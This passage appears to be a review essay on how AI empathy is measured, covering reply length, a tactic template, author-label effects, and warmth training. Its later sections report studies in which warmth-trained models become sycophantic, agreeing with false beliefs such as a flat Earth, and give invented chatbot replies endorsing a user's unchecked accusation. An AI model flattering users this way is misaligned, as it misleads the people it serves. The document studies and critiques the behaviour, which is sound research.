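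If length raises scores, developers can raise them just by making answers longer. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that length predicts compassion ratings and recommends thorough responses. But *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found chatbots' longer answers harder to read than physicians'. Following the recommendation could therefore raise a chatbot's empathy score while making its answers less useful to patients.

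Some researchers adjust for length statistically instead of changing it. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, collected 3,652 replies to people who had received abusive comments online. The writers were 604 members of the public, 216 mental health professionals and four language models from 2024. In a second study, 431 people imagined receiving one of the comments and rated three replies, one each from a member of the public, a professional and GPT-4o. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o's replies made them feel more heard (5.43) than the professionals' (4.15) or the public's (4.39). This result held after adjusting for length, and length did not predict how heard people felt.

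The adjustment is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had chosen 18 replies from each kind of writer to be typical of that writer in length. Length and authorship therefore varied largely together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. A safer method is to make the replies equally long before anyone rates them. *EmPO* (2024) took a step in this direction after finding that longer replies influenced its human raters. It had a model write shorter messages, which cut the model's average reply from 152 characters to 75, close to the human average of 65.

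### Ten tactics and one template

To find out what AI replies have in common besides length, Gueorguieva and colleagues identified ten "tactics" that a reader can point to in a text. Seven of them matter for what follows:

- X, emotional expression, such as saying one is sorry
- V, validation of the person's feelings
- P, paraphrasing what the person said
- E, empowerment, or praise for the person's character or abilities
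- R, reappraisal, or offering another way to see the situation
- A, advice
- I, information

The other three are self-disclosure, offers of personal help, and questions.

Three raters marked which phrase in each sentence used which tactic. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.78 on 100 replies containing 787 sentences, and one of them then coded the rest. The researchers turned each reply into a string of letters, counting consecutive repeats of a tactic once. They then searched for patterns that matched many replies and covered as much of each as possible.

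The patterns are regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Square brackets mean "any one of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more times", and a question mark means "once or not at all". The shortest pattern is X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+, starting from the first letter of the string. The table applies it to GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm.

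| Part of the pattern | What it allows | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| X? | An emotional expression, or nothing | Says it is sorry to hear this (X) |
| [PV]+ | Paraphrasing and validation, in any order | Restates the rage and frustration (P), then calls strong feelings about a hobby understandable (V) |
| [XE]? | An emotional expression or empowerment, or nothing | Expresses concern (X) |
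| [AIP]+ | Advice, information and paraphrasing, in any order | Restates the extreme reactions and self-harm (P) |

The full template adds two more rounds of [VXER]+ followed by [AIP]+. In this reply, those rounds match more validation and then a numbered list of suggestions, from limiting playing time to seeing a therapist. The template covers 80.8% of the reply.

The template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies, depending on the model, and covered 85% to 92% of each matching reply on average. It matched 40% of the human replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues then tried the same template on replies to 1,000 new posts, using an LLM classifier to mark the tactics. The template matched 60% to 83% of replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, but only 6.4% of the top-voted human comments on the same posts.

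The template is less rigid than a form letter, since it allows seven of the ten tactics in alternating groups after the opening, and what the model paraphrases depends on the post. Some of the variety in human replies also comes from self-disclosure. The first three models never disclosed personal experience, while 17% of the paid writers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments did. The template has no place for self-disclosure, so a reply that opens with "I lost my dad too" can't match. Self-disclosure doesn't always make a reply more supportive, and the Lend an Ear scheme subtracts points for turning the conversation to oneself.

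### What the template explains

Most AI replies follow a template that most human replies don't. This could explain why readers prefer AI replies, but the study doesn't show that the template causes the preference, because AI replies differ from human ones in many ways that could raise ratings with or without it. When coders compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, the largest difference was that physicians seemed more hurried (1.82 standard deviations). ChatGPT's answers also showed more personalised, active listening (1.57), encouraged follow-up more (1.44) and had a clearer structure (1.38). The gap for validating feelings or expressing concern was smaller (0.79).

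About 117 of the 290 human replies matched the full template. If the template itself raises ratings, those replies should score higher than the other 173. Ideally, the comparison would adjust for who wrote them. A stronger test would be to rewrite human replies to follow the template, and AI replies to depart from it, while keeping the facts, advice and length the same.

Even if the template raises ratings, it can't do much to distinguish one chatbot from another. All three models in the first study used it in more than 80% of their replies, and their average ratings differed by only 0.06 points. An instrument whose scores depend mainly on the template would distinguish AI from people but give nearly every chatbot the same score.

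The template may also work less well over a whole conversation. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for the ten tactics in 322 emotional-support conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The models reused a tactic in their next turn 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters in a separate set of conversations. Longer replies make some repetition inevitable because they contain more tactics. But the models were also much more likely to use a tactic if it had appeared in their previous turn than if it hadn't, while for people the previous turn made little difference. Users were somewhat less willing to return to a chatbot that repeated itself more (a correlation of −0.29), a pattern that can't be seen by rating a single reply.

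Zhan and colleagues then trained small models to vary their tactics, and an LLM judge's empathy score rose by an average of 25.3%. Most of that gain came from rewarding the quality of replies. For the larger model, that reward alone raised the score from 3.75 to 4.62 out of 5, and adding a reward for variety brought it to 4.67. Replies also grew from 75 words to 205 with the quality reward alone and to 170 with both rewards. Human supporters, whose replies averaged 21 words, scored 2.90. The same doubts about length therefore apply to this judge's scores as to the human ratings.

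### Changing what users read before the reply

An experiment in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating style. In it, 234 people in the United States told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and, separately, about a recent situation that had brought up difficult feelings. GPT-4o wrote every reply from the same prompt, and the replies were usually a sentence or so of neutral advice. Before each reply, two of the three groups saw the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds. One group saw statements about being supportive and validating, and the other saw statements about expertise and reliable evidence. These statements came from a separate prompt and did not record how the model had produced its advice.

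Participants rated the chatbot on PETS, the perceived-empathy scale with two sub-scores, from 0 to 100.

| "Thinking" shown | Emotional responsiveness | Understanding and trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally supportive | 49.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| Expert | 39.2 | 71.6 | 52.2 |
| None | 35.2 | 61.7 | 45.8 |

Supportive thinking raised the total score by 9.8 points compared with no thinking, or about 0.4 standard deviations. That is similar to the gap between the models and the paid human writers, though the scales and designs differ. Part of the effect could come from the five-second pause, which some participants took as a sign of careful consideration. Comparing the two thinking groups avoids this problem because both groups saw a panel for the same length of time. Supportive thinking scored 9.9 points higher than expert thinking on emotional responsiveness, which was statistically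 significant, but the 3.4-point difference in the total score was not.

Compared with no thinking, expert thinking significantly raised the sub-score for understanding and trust, but not the one for emotional responsiveness. This difference is better evidence that the two sub-scores are distinct than their correlation of 0.84 in the original validation study.

The supportive statements did not help everyone. Some participants called the thinking patronising, weird or inauthentic. Others expected a warmer, more personal answer after reading it, and the plain advice disappointed them. One participant who had described a habit said the problem didn't need deep emotional support. The average score can therefore be higher even when the warmth doesn't help some users.

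The advice came from the same prompt in every group, so a higher score is poor evidence that the chatbot understood the user's problem better. The supportive statements did sometimes name the user's feelings, so one could argue that they were empathic messages and that the score should have risen.

### Is wording part of empathy?

Calling all of this "style" assumes that wording is separate from empathy, which some researchers reject. Bergner and colleagues treat empathic listening as a linguistic construct. Someone reading a text message has only its words to go by, so perspective-taking, validation and support for taking action have to appear in those words. On this view, the bereaved woman gains nothing from a friend who feels for her but writes "that's rough". By the same reasoning, a chatbot that writes the right things has done what the score is supposed to measure. Ong says much the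 same in the Association for Psychological Science article: "It has learned all the right things to say."

This is a good defence of scores for expressed empathy, which should reward validation and paraphrasing even when they come in a predictable order. It doesn't justify rewarding a numbered list or an extra hundred words, which aren't empathic in themselves.

Scores for expressed empathy also depend on who does the scoring. On perspective-taking, GPT-4o rated the models' replies 3.2 to 3.5 points higher than the human replies on a seven-point scale. When people rated a selection of GPT-4o's replies and the human ones, the gap was 0.7 to 0.8 points. The selection may explain some of the difference, but a language model may also overrate phrasing typical of language models. HEART's model judges similarly tended to overrate warm, unspecific replies.

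Words alone may also fail to convey everything people mean by empathy. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy changes what people expect of a relationship, including how close it will be and how committed the other person is. Empathy that is automated or takes little effort gives the recipient less information about the future. If a colleague writes the bereaved woman a clumsy note and then takes her shift, the note was a better signal than a polished message from someone who never contacts her again. A rating of the text can't measure how well a message predicts the sender's later behavior.

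The defence fails for claims about ability, because sympathy that would suit anyone in the same position doesn't show that a chatbot understands the individual.

### Tests that would tell the two apart

Researchers could test how much of a score is style by giving replies to the wrong people. They could take a chatbot's reply to one bereaved person and show it to another, changing names and obvious facts to hide the swap, and also show it to someone with an unrelated problem. Suppose replies score 4.2 with the person they were written for, 3.8 with another bereaved person and 1.8 with someone worried about an exam. Fitting the topic would then account for 2.0 of the 2.4 points between the best and worst match, and fitting the individual would account for 0.4.

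The people in trouble should rate the replies themselves, since outsiders can't check whether a reply matches what they feel. If their ratings barely fell after a swap, the score would still measure how the replies made them feel, but it would be weak evidence that the chatbot had understood them.

Another test uses situations where the usual warmth is the wrong response. A person may want one fact quickly, be angry about the chatbot's own mistake, or need to hear that they have hurt someone. A system that recognizes what a person needs should change its approach, while one that relies on a warm template should do worse. *EIBench* includes situations of this kind in its boundary-holding scenarios.

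The AI advantage may disappear in some medical settings. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a 2026 study of end-of-life care, health professionals gave high empathy ratings to about 42% of AI explanations and 43% of physicians'. When physicians revised the AI drafts, the figure was 85%. The revisions may have added something the AI drafts lacked, but these ratings alone don't show what.

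Studies in cancer care have produced conflicting results. *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) found that people with cancer rated chatbots' replies as more empathic than physicians'. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel gave chatbot and physician replies the same median empathy score for messages about patient education, and the spread of ratings slightly favoured the physicians. The two studies used different chatbots, questions and physicians. To find out which difference matters, researchers would need one chatbot and one group of physicians to answer both sets of questions in replies of equal length.

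## What readers' beliefs about the author do to the score

In most of the experiments where AI replies outscored human ones, readers were not told whether a person or an AI wrote each reply. Chatbot users usually know that no person is writing back, and knowing this can change how they judge the same words. The label effect is the change in a reply's rating caused by telling readers that a person or an AI wrote it.

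### Crossing the author with the label

If readers see AI replies marked "AI" and human replies marked "human", a difference in ratings could come from the writing or from the label. A crossed design separates the two by showing each kind of reply to some readers with the right label and to others with the wrong one. The averages below are cognitive empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, from the first of two experiments in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026).

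| | Readers told that a person wrote it | Readers told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 4.18 | 3.98 |

GPT-4's texts average 4.08 across the two labels and people's texts average 3.56, so the effect of the writing (the difference between the rows) is 0.52. Texts average 3.88 with a human label and 3.76 with an AI label, so the effect of the label (the difference between the columns) is 0.12.

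Outside experiments most labels are true, so people compare only the 3.98 with the 3.58. That gap of 0.40 is the effect of the writing minus the effect of the label (0.52 − 0.12), as it would be in any table of this kind. A study that uses only true labels can therefore find AI ahead, level or behind, depending on the size of each effect, and it can't measure the two separately.

### People who receive the reply themselves

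*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an early crossed experiment. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with, received a reply and rated how heard and understood it made them feel. Replies from Bing Chat made recipients feel more heard than replies from untrained people, but recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI (USC, 2024). When the labels were true, recipients felt equally heard by AI and by people (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*). The AI label must therefore have lowered ratings by about as much as the AI's wording raised them.

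*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of label experiments, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, so the experiments cover only the bottom row of the table. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. Those who believed a person had written it rated it 0.34 standard deviations higher for empathy. Across the nine studies, the human label also produced more positive emotions and fewer negative ones, and the effect held for replies of different lengths and from different language models.

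Some participants who were told the writer was human suspected that the writer had used AI, and they gave lower ratings. Their suspicion was correct, and a more convincing label might have had a larger effect.

Dora Zhao, a Stanford student, repeated that first study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (2025) found a label effect of 0.47 standard deviations among 272 participants. The smaller sample makes this estimate less precise than the original, but it gives no sign that people had stopped caring about the label by late 2025.

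### People who only read the reply

Ovsyannikova and her co-authors compared outside readers' responses to unlabelled and correctly labelled replies. GPT-4 and human writers answered ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, and readers saw one GPT-4 reply and one human reply side by side. The human writers were either the best of a group recruited online or trained volunteers from a crisis line.

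When replies weren't labeled as AI or human, readers rated GPT-4's replies 0.65 points more compassionate than the selected writers' on a five-point scale. Labels cut that lead to 0.27, and cut GPT-4's lead over the crisis responders from 0.83 to 0.38. Both leads shrank by more than half, but readers who saw the labels still chose GPT-4's reply as the better answer 57% and 62% of the time in the two comparisons. The AI label may have lowered GPT-4's ratings, or the human label may have raised the human replies' ratings.

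Festor and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plans for both of their experiments. They used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant rated five pieces, all with the same author label. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to ratings of overall quality or of any of three kinds of empathy. However, the manipulation was weak. Of the 931 people recruited, 288 couldn't correctly recall what the instructions had said about the author, and the analysis left them out.

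The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page beside a matching emoji. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of affective empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. Who actually wrote the text had a larger effect on cognitive empathy, where GPT-4's texts averaged 4.17 and people's 3.50, and a clear effect on empathic concern, where GPT-4's averaged 4.28 and people's 3.93.

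Festor and colleagues conclude that features of the wording drive perceptions of empathy more than beliefs about the author do. This fits their results for cognitive empathy and concern, but for affective empathy the label mattered and the true author made no significant difference. The label may also affect the other two measures. In the second experiment, its p-values were 0.04 for cognitive empathy and 0.012 for concern, which missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01 but would have passed the more usual 0.05.

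### Why the label effect varies

These results are more similar than their headlines suggest. On five-point scales, labels reduced GPT-4's lead by 0.38 and 0.45 points in Ovsyannikova's two comparisons, and the AI label lowered scores by 0.31 to 0.33 points on the two measures it significantly affected in Festor's second experiment. The effect of 0.34 standard deviations in Rubin's first study also falls within the confidence interval for affective empathy in Festor's second experiment (0.07 to 0.36).

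Some of the remaining variation probably comes from the questions. To measure affective empathy, Festor and colleagues asked whether the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations" as the person seeking advice. Anyone who believes an AI wrote the text has a good reason to say no. To measure cognitive empathy, they asked whether the author seemed to detect the person's emotional state, which a reader can judge largely from the text.

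Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern when they prompted the AI to emphasise understanding, sharing a feeling or caring. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated the replies about understanding almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, but rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they were labelled as human. In Zhao's replication, the label effect was significant for affective empathy and concern but not for cognitive empathy (p = 0.078). A significant result beside a non-significant one doesn't prove that the effects differ, but three sets of experiments now point in the same direction.

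The rater's role may matter too. "I'm here for you" is a promise to the recipient, who has reason to care whether anyone will keep it, while an outside reader may only judge whether it was a kind thing to write. This would explain why true labels erased the AI's lead among Yin's recipients but only halved it among Ovsyannikova's readers. However, the two studies also used different models and human writers, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A better test would show the same replies, under both labels, to recipients and outside readers.

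The choice of texts may have weakened the effect in Festor's experiments. The researchers picked the 50 texts from each source that earlier readers had found most human, and the GPT-4 texts were written under instructions to sound human. Such texts may give readers fewer reminders that an AI wrote them.

Medical advice can score lower for empathy even when readers believe AI was only partly involved. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) compared three labels among 1,050 people. Advice labelled as human scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy than advice labelled as AI, and 0.26 higher than advice labelled as the joint work of a person and an AI. A doctor who edits an AI draft and says so may therefore score as low for empathy as if the AI had written it alone.

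### Rating AI higher and choosing a person

In all these experiments the researchers decided who would answer, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants decide. In three studies, people imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, they described six situations of their own, chose who should answer each, and later received replies to up to two. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in every study except the third, which borrowed its replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments.

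| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 (own situations) | 148 online | Other people online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

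The ratings measured only empathy, except in Study 1, where they combined empathy with how comforted, validated and connected to the responder people felt. In the other three studies, AI replies also made people feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues call this combination the AI empathy choice paradox.

The preference for people was consistent but modest, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, which weakens the ratings as evidence. Someone might ask the AI about problems where good wording is enough and take other problems to a person. In the fourth study, each participant's human reply and AI reply answered different situations, so the situation could explain part of the 0.26-point lead.

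Participants chose before reading the reply, so their choice shows what they expected or valued about the source, while their rating mostly concerns the message. Someone can prefer a person's company and still find the AI's message better. But the paradox shows that an empathy rating leaves out something people want when they seek empathy. That may not be specific to empathy, since Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that a general reluctance to rely on algorithms could produce the same choices.

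Rubin and colleagues found a more striking version of this preference when they let participants choose between an immediate AI reply and waiting for a person. Many waited, some only so that a person would read their story without replying. Since these participants would get no reply, ratings of replies could not measure what they gained.

### Talking with a chatbot and reading a transcript

Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy: How AI Chatbots Shape Conversation Perception*, analysed ratings from people who took part in the conversations rather than from people who read transcripts of them. In 155 text conversations about news articles, 96 participants talked with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and the rest talked with another person. The chatbots were instructed to act like a highly empathetic person, but a "Bot:" tag identified their messages.

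Participants rated the chatbots lower than human partners on every measure of empathy, including cognitive empathy, yet rated the conversations with chatbots as better overall. The empathy ratings reverse the usual result from outside raters. The main question was whether the partner had "genuine empathy", and that wording could easily lead people to rate a chatbot lower.

The label may not fully explain the lower ratings, because GPT-4o also rated the chatbots as less empathic without being told which partners were chatbots. It may have recognised them from their style. The chatbots had to keep their messages to two sentences and discuss an old news story, so they had less chance to show the skills that earn high ratings when someone describes a personal loss. The label always matched the actual author, so the study can't separate these explanations.

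Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4o's ratings as aligned with those of users, which is true of the average difference between chatbots and people but not of individual conversations. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with users' ratings at only 0.06 for chatbots and 0.20 for human partners. GPT-4o's ratings were therefore almost no help in identifying the conversations in which a user had felt empathy from the chatbot.

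Users who know they are talking to a chatbot can still give it high ratings. The technology workers in SENSE-7, for example, gave average ratings of around 4 out of 5. Outside readers can show how a reply comes across to someone with nothing at stake, but their ratings are a poor substitute for the recipient's when the claim is that a chatbot makes people feel understood.

### Should researchers hide the author?

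If the same words earn different scores under different labels, the score depends partly on who readers believe wrote them. This affects comparisons between AI and people, and it may also change how chatbots rank against each other, because the penalty for an AI label appears to be larger for replies that stress shared feeling and care. An equal penalty would leave the chatbots' ranking unchanged. Suppose the warm, general reply to the bereaved woman scores 4.4 without a label and the plain, specific one scores 4.2. If an AI label lowers the first score by 0.6 points and the second by 0.2, the specific reply ranks higher, 4.0 to 3.8.

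Researchers who see the label effect as bias would remove it by blinding, or hiding the author from the rater. Their argument is very strong for expressed empathy, because a label doesn't change the reply. An AI label can also lower the score of a text that a person wrote with real concern, in which case the rater is wrong about the author. In the study by Reis and his colleagues, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability by about as much as ratings of empathy, which looks like general distrust. In both of Festor's experiments, people with more positive attitudes to AI gave higher ratings. A chatbot's labelled score could therefore rise over the years only because the public had come to like AI more.

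*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) adds the philosophical argument that the value of empathy doesn't depend solely on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy keeps its value even if the child doubts it is genuine, and therapy can be worthwhile for people who distrust psychologists.

An opposing view holds that blinding removes part of what the rating should measure, because whether "I care about you" is true depends on who sent it. The psychologist Anat Perry, a co-author of the Rubin studies, argues that people value human empathy partly because it takes effort, which signals that the recipient matters. A reader who lowers a rating after learning that nobody made that effort is using relevant information. A prejudice against AI would probably lower ratings of every kind of empathy, but the penalty seems to fall mainly on sharing and caring, where the author's nature matters most.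 Zhou (2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared interactions with artificial agents and with people, and found that people attribute less agency and responsibility to artificial agents, so the label evidently changes what readers believe about the source of the words.

In all four of Wenger's studies, however, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than into the human ones, even though they knew the source. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by how detailed the reply was. Either way, their lower opinion of AI as a source can't have come from a belief that its replies are effortless.

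Daryl Cameron, one of Wenger's co-authors, says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that researchers should take people at their word when people say they find AI empathy valuable. By the same principle, researchers should believe recipients who say they feel less cared for after learning that an AI wrote the message.

Some questions could separate bias from a reasonable change of mind. Researchers could ask the bereaved woman whether a reply correctly named her guilt. The answer doesn't depend on who wrote the reply, so if an AI label lowered her rating, both sides should call the drop bias. If the label lowered only her rating of how cared for she felt, it would have changed her view of the sender, and defenders of labelled ratings would say she was right to consider who sent the reply.

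Festor's first experiment included a group that wasn't told who had written the advice. On all four measures, for both human and GPT-4 texts, this group's average was closer to the average with a human label than to the average with an AI label. For concern in GPT-4's texts, the averages were 4.32 with a human label, 4.27 with none and 4.13 with an AI label. These differences are small, and the texts had been selected to sound human, but the results suggest that readers assume a human author unless told otherwise. A blind rating may then estimate how readers would receive a chatbot's words if a person had sent them. Blind ratings therefore suit claims about wording, but claims about how users experience a chatbot require ratings from people who know they are talking to one.

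## Telling empathy apart from agreement, warmth and general ability

Even when readers know who wrote a reply, they may give it a high empathy score because it takes the user's side, sounds friendly or comes from a more capable model. A score with good discriminant validity would not rise for these reasons alone. Agreement is the most worrying reason because a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can do harm. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, and it includes echoing a user's opinions even when those opinions are wrong.

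### A friend accused of betrayal

Suppose a user's boss has found out that she is looking for another job. She had told only her friend Dana, so she is certain that Dana betrayed her, and she is hurt and furious. She hasn't checked whether the boss could have heard it some other way. Three chatbots reply:

- Validating the feeling: "It hurts to think a friend passed on something you told her in private. Have you been able to ask Dana about it?"
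- Endorsing the belief: "It was Dana. Nobody else knew. Stop telling her things."
- Doing both: "I'm so sorry. Of course you're hurt, because Dana betrayed you. You deserve better friends."

The ratings below are invented but plausible. The first three items come from existing rating schemes, none of which includes the last item.

| Item | Validates the feeling | Endorses the belief | Does both |
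|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME: emotional reactions (0 to 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lend an Ear: validating feelings (1 to 5) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Perceived Empathy: would feel affirmed (1 to 7) | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| States the user's suspicion as fact | No | Yes | Yes |

The EPITOME and Lend an Ear items can't distinguish the reply that only validates the feeling from the one that also accepts the claim about Dana, because they measure only sympathy. The question about feeling affirmed favours agreement, since a user who is sure of her story may hear doubt in "Have you been able to ask Dana?" Her high rating for the third reply would accurately reflect the empathy she perceived, but it would be poor evidence of concern for her welfare, because the reply could lead her to lose a friend who did nothing wrong.

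Adding an item on endorsement solves part of the problem, and researchers can also vary the user's message. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that a model's sycophancy depends on how certain the user claims to be and on the perspective of the message. The user could say in one version that she knows Dana did it and in another that she only suspects it, with the same hurt in both. A chatbot that responds to the feeling should be equally kind both times, and no more willing to blame Dana when the user sounds surer.

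### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style changes the content of a model's answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 donated ChatGPT conversations to make them warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging in size from Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

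An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the rewriting instructions. Replies had to express empathy specific to the user's situation, validate feelings and offer reassurance. They also had to use an inclusive "we", an informal style and the tone of a trusted friend. The training combined expressed empathy with friendliness and closeness, so its results can't be attributed to empathy alone. The 2026 title drops "empathetic".

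The warm models made more errors than the original models on medical questions (8.6 percentage points more), common misconceptions (8.4), conspiracy theories (5.4) and trivia (4.9). The average increase was 7.43 points, after accounting for differences between models and tasks. The range given in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above these averages. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user combined a false belief with an emotional statement.

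In one of their examples, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model says it is sorry to hear that and agrees. A judge that scores only sympathy would prefer the warm model's reply.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so training on these conversations did not alone cause the large losses.

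### Was warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They argue that much of the damage comes from training a model on chat conversations and then testing it on very different material, such as short factual questions. To separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of warmth, they built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on different versions of it. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, another made every reply warm using Ibrahim's instructions, and an "adaptive" version varied the tone by subject. They then ran 11 tests, including one in which GPT-4o scored the empathy of replies to mental health questions from 1 to 5. The table shows some results for two of the models.

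| Model and test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Llama, honesty | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama, empathy | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| DeepSeek, mathematics | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek, honesty | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek, empathy | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

DeepSeek's scores fell sharply after training on the warm replies (last column), but they fell even more after training on the original replies (middle column), so the losses can't be attributed to warmth. Across the three models, leaving out the empathy test, the warm version scored higher than the original version in 16 of 30 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in three.

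Warm replies, by contrast, scored 0.96 to 1.30 points higher on empathy than the original replies in all three models. The empathy score can rise this much without any general gain in ability, which is good evidence that it measures something else. But the researchers changed only the tone, so the score may largely measure warmth.

The paper's title overstates its results. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Most of the general losses disappeared, but honesty still fell in all three models trained to be warm throughout (by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13). Honesty here means not contradicting one's own stated beliefs under pressure. The models trained to adapt their tone were more honest than the warm ones in every case. This experiment had no version with an unaltered tone, and the honesty test has only 125 questions, so the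 smaller differences are uncertain.

Training also can't easily explain the results of their prompt tests, because prompting a model doesn't train it. GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell steadily from 0.915 to 0.846 as the prompts asked for more warmth. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages kept the score at 0.904. But Llama's score rose from 0.390 to 0.646 with Ibrahim's warm prompt, so the effect of warmth depends on the model.

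### How far the two studies conflict

The results conflict directly on whether training on these conversations does damage without added warmth. Ibrahim's cold-trained models suggest that it does little, and Shi's models trained on the original replies suggest that it does a lot. Both could be right, because the cold-trained models were Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters and nearly ten times as many conversations. Small models may forget more. The two controls also differ, since a cold rewrite makes replies direct and concise, whereas ChatGPT's original replies keep whatever tone and padding they had.

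The studies measured sycophancy in very different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues added a false belief to a factual question, so agreeing with the user meant making an error. Shi and colleagues described a user with a particular opinion on philosophy, language research or politics, then asked the model to choose an answer. Before any training, their three models chose the user's opinion at least 93% of the time. Warmth could therefore increase agreement only slightly, so this test can't show whether Ibrahim's finding was wrong.

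A fairer test would train separate copies of one large model on warm, cold and unaltered versions of the same replies, then ask each copy factual questions with and without a false belief in the prompt. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to conclude that constant warmth can make some models less accurate or honest, and that a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the effect.

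### A benchmark for the empathy judges

Shi and colleagues also tested automatic tools that score empathy. Their Empathy Preference Benchmark contains everyday questions with no single correct answer, and factual or reasoning questions that have one. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a non-empathetic reply with similar content and length, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5. Each tool then compared the empathetic reply with each of the other two and had to pick the more empathetic one.

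Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings in 80% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 78%. The researchers' own trained evaluators agreed in 70% to 78%. These averages include the pairs with a short reply, where length could help a judge. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini were less reliable when the differences were subtle.

SocioT Warmth, an automatic measure of friendly language, agreed with people only 31% of the time when comparing the empathy of two replies. That is worse than chance, unless people often gave both replies the same rating. Ibrahim and colleagues had used this kind of measure to track how warm their models became, and human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The measure may therefore work for warmth, but the low agreement shows that it is a poor substitute for an empathy rating.

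Matching the two replies for length and content makes the benchmark a better test of empathy than most, but it also prevents the benchmark from detecting a preference for agreement. Both replies to a factual question start from the correct answer, so a judge never has to choose between a kind reply that corrects the user and one that tells them something false, and a judge with a strong preference for flattery could still score well.

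The GPT-4o and Gemini judges are instructed to reserve the top score for replies that are "highly compassionate, validating, nuanced, and emotionally precise", and not to confuse empathy with correctness. This is a defensible definition of expressed empathy, but a judge following it could give the third reply about Dana full marks and mark down a reply as "invalidating" for questioning the user's story. Anyone who uses such a score to train a chatbot also needs a separate score for accuracy.

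### Does general ability carry over?

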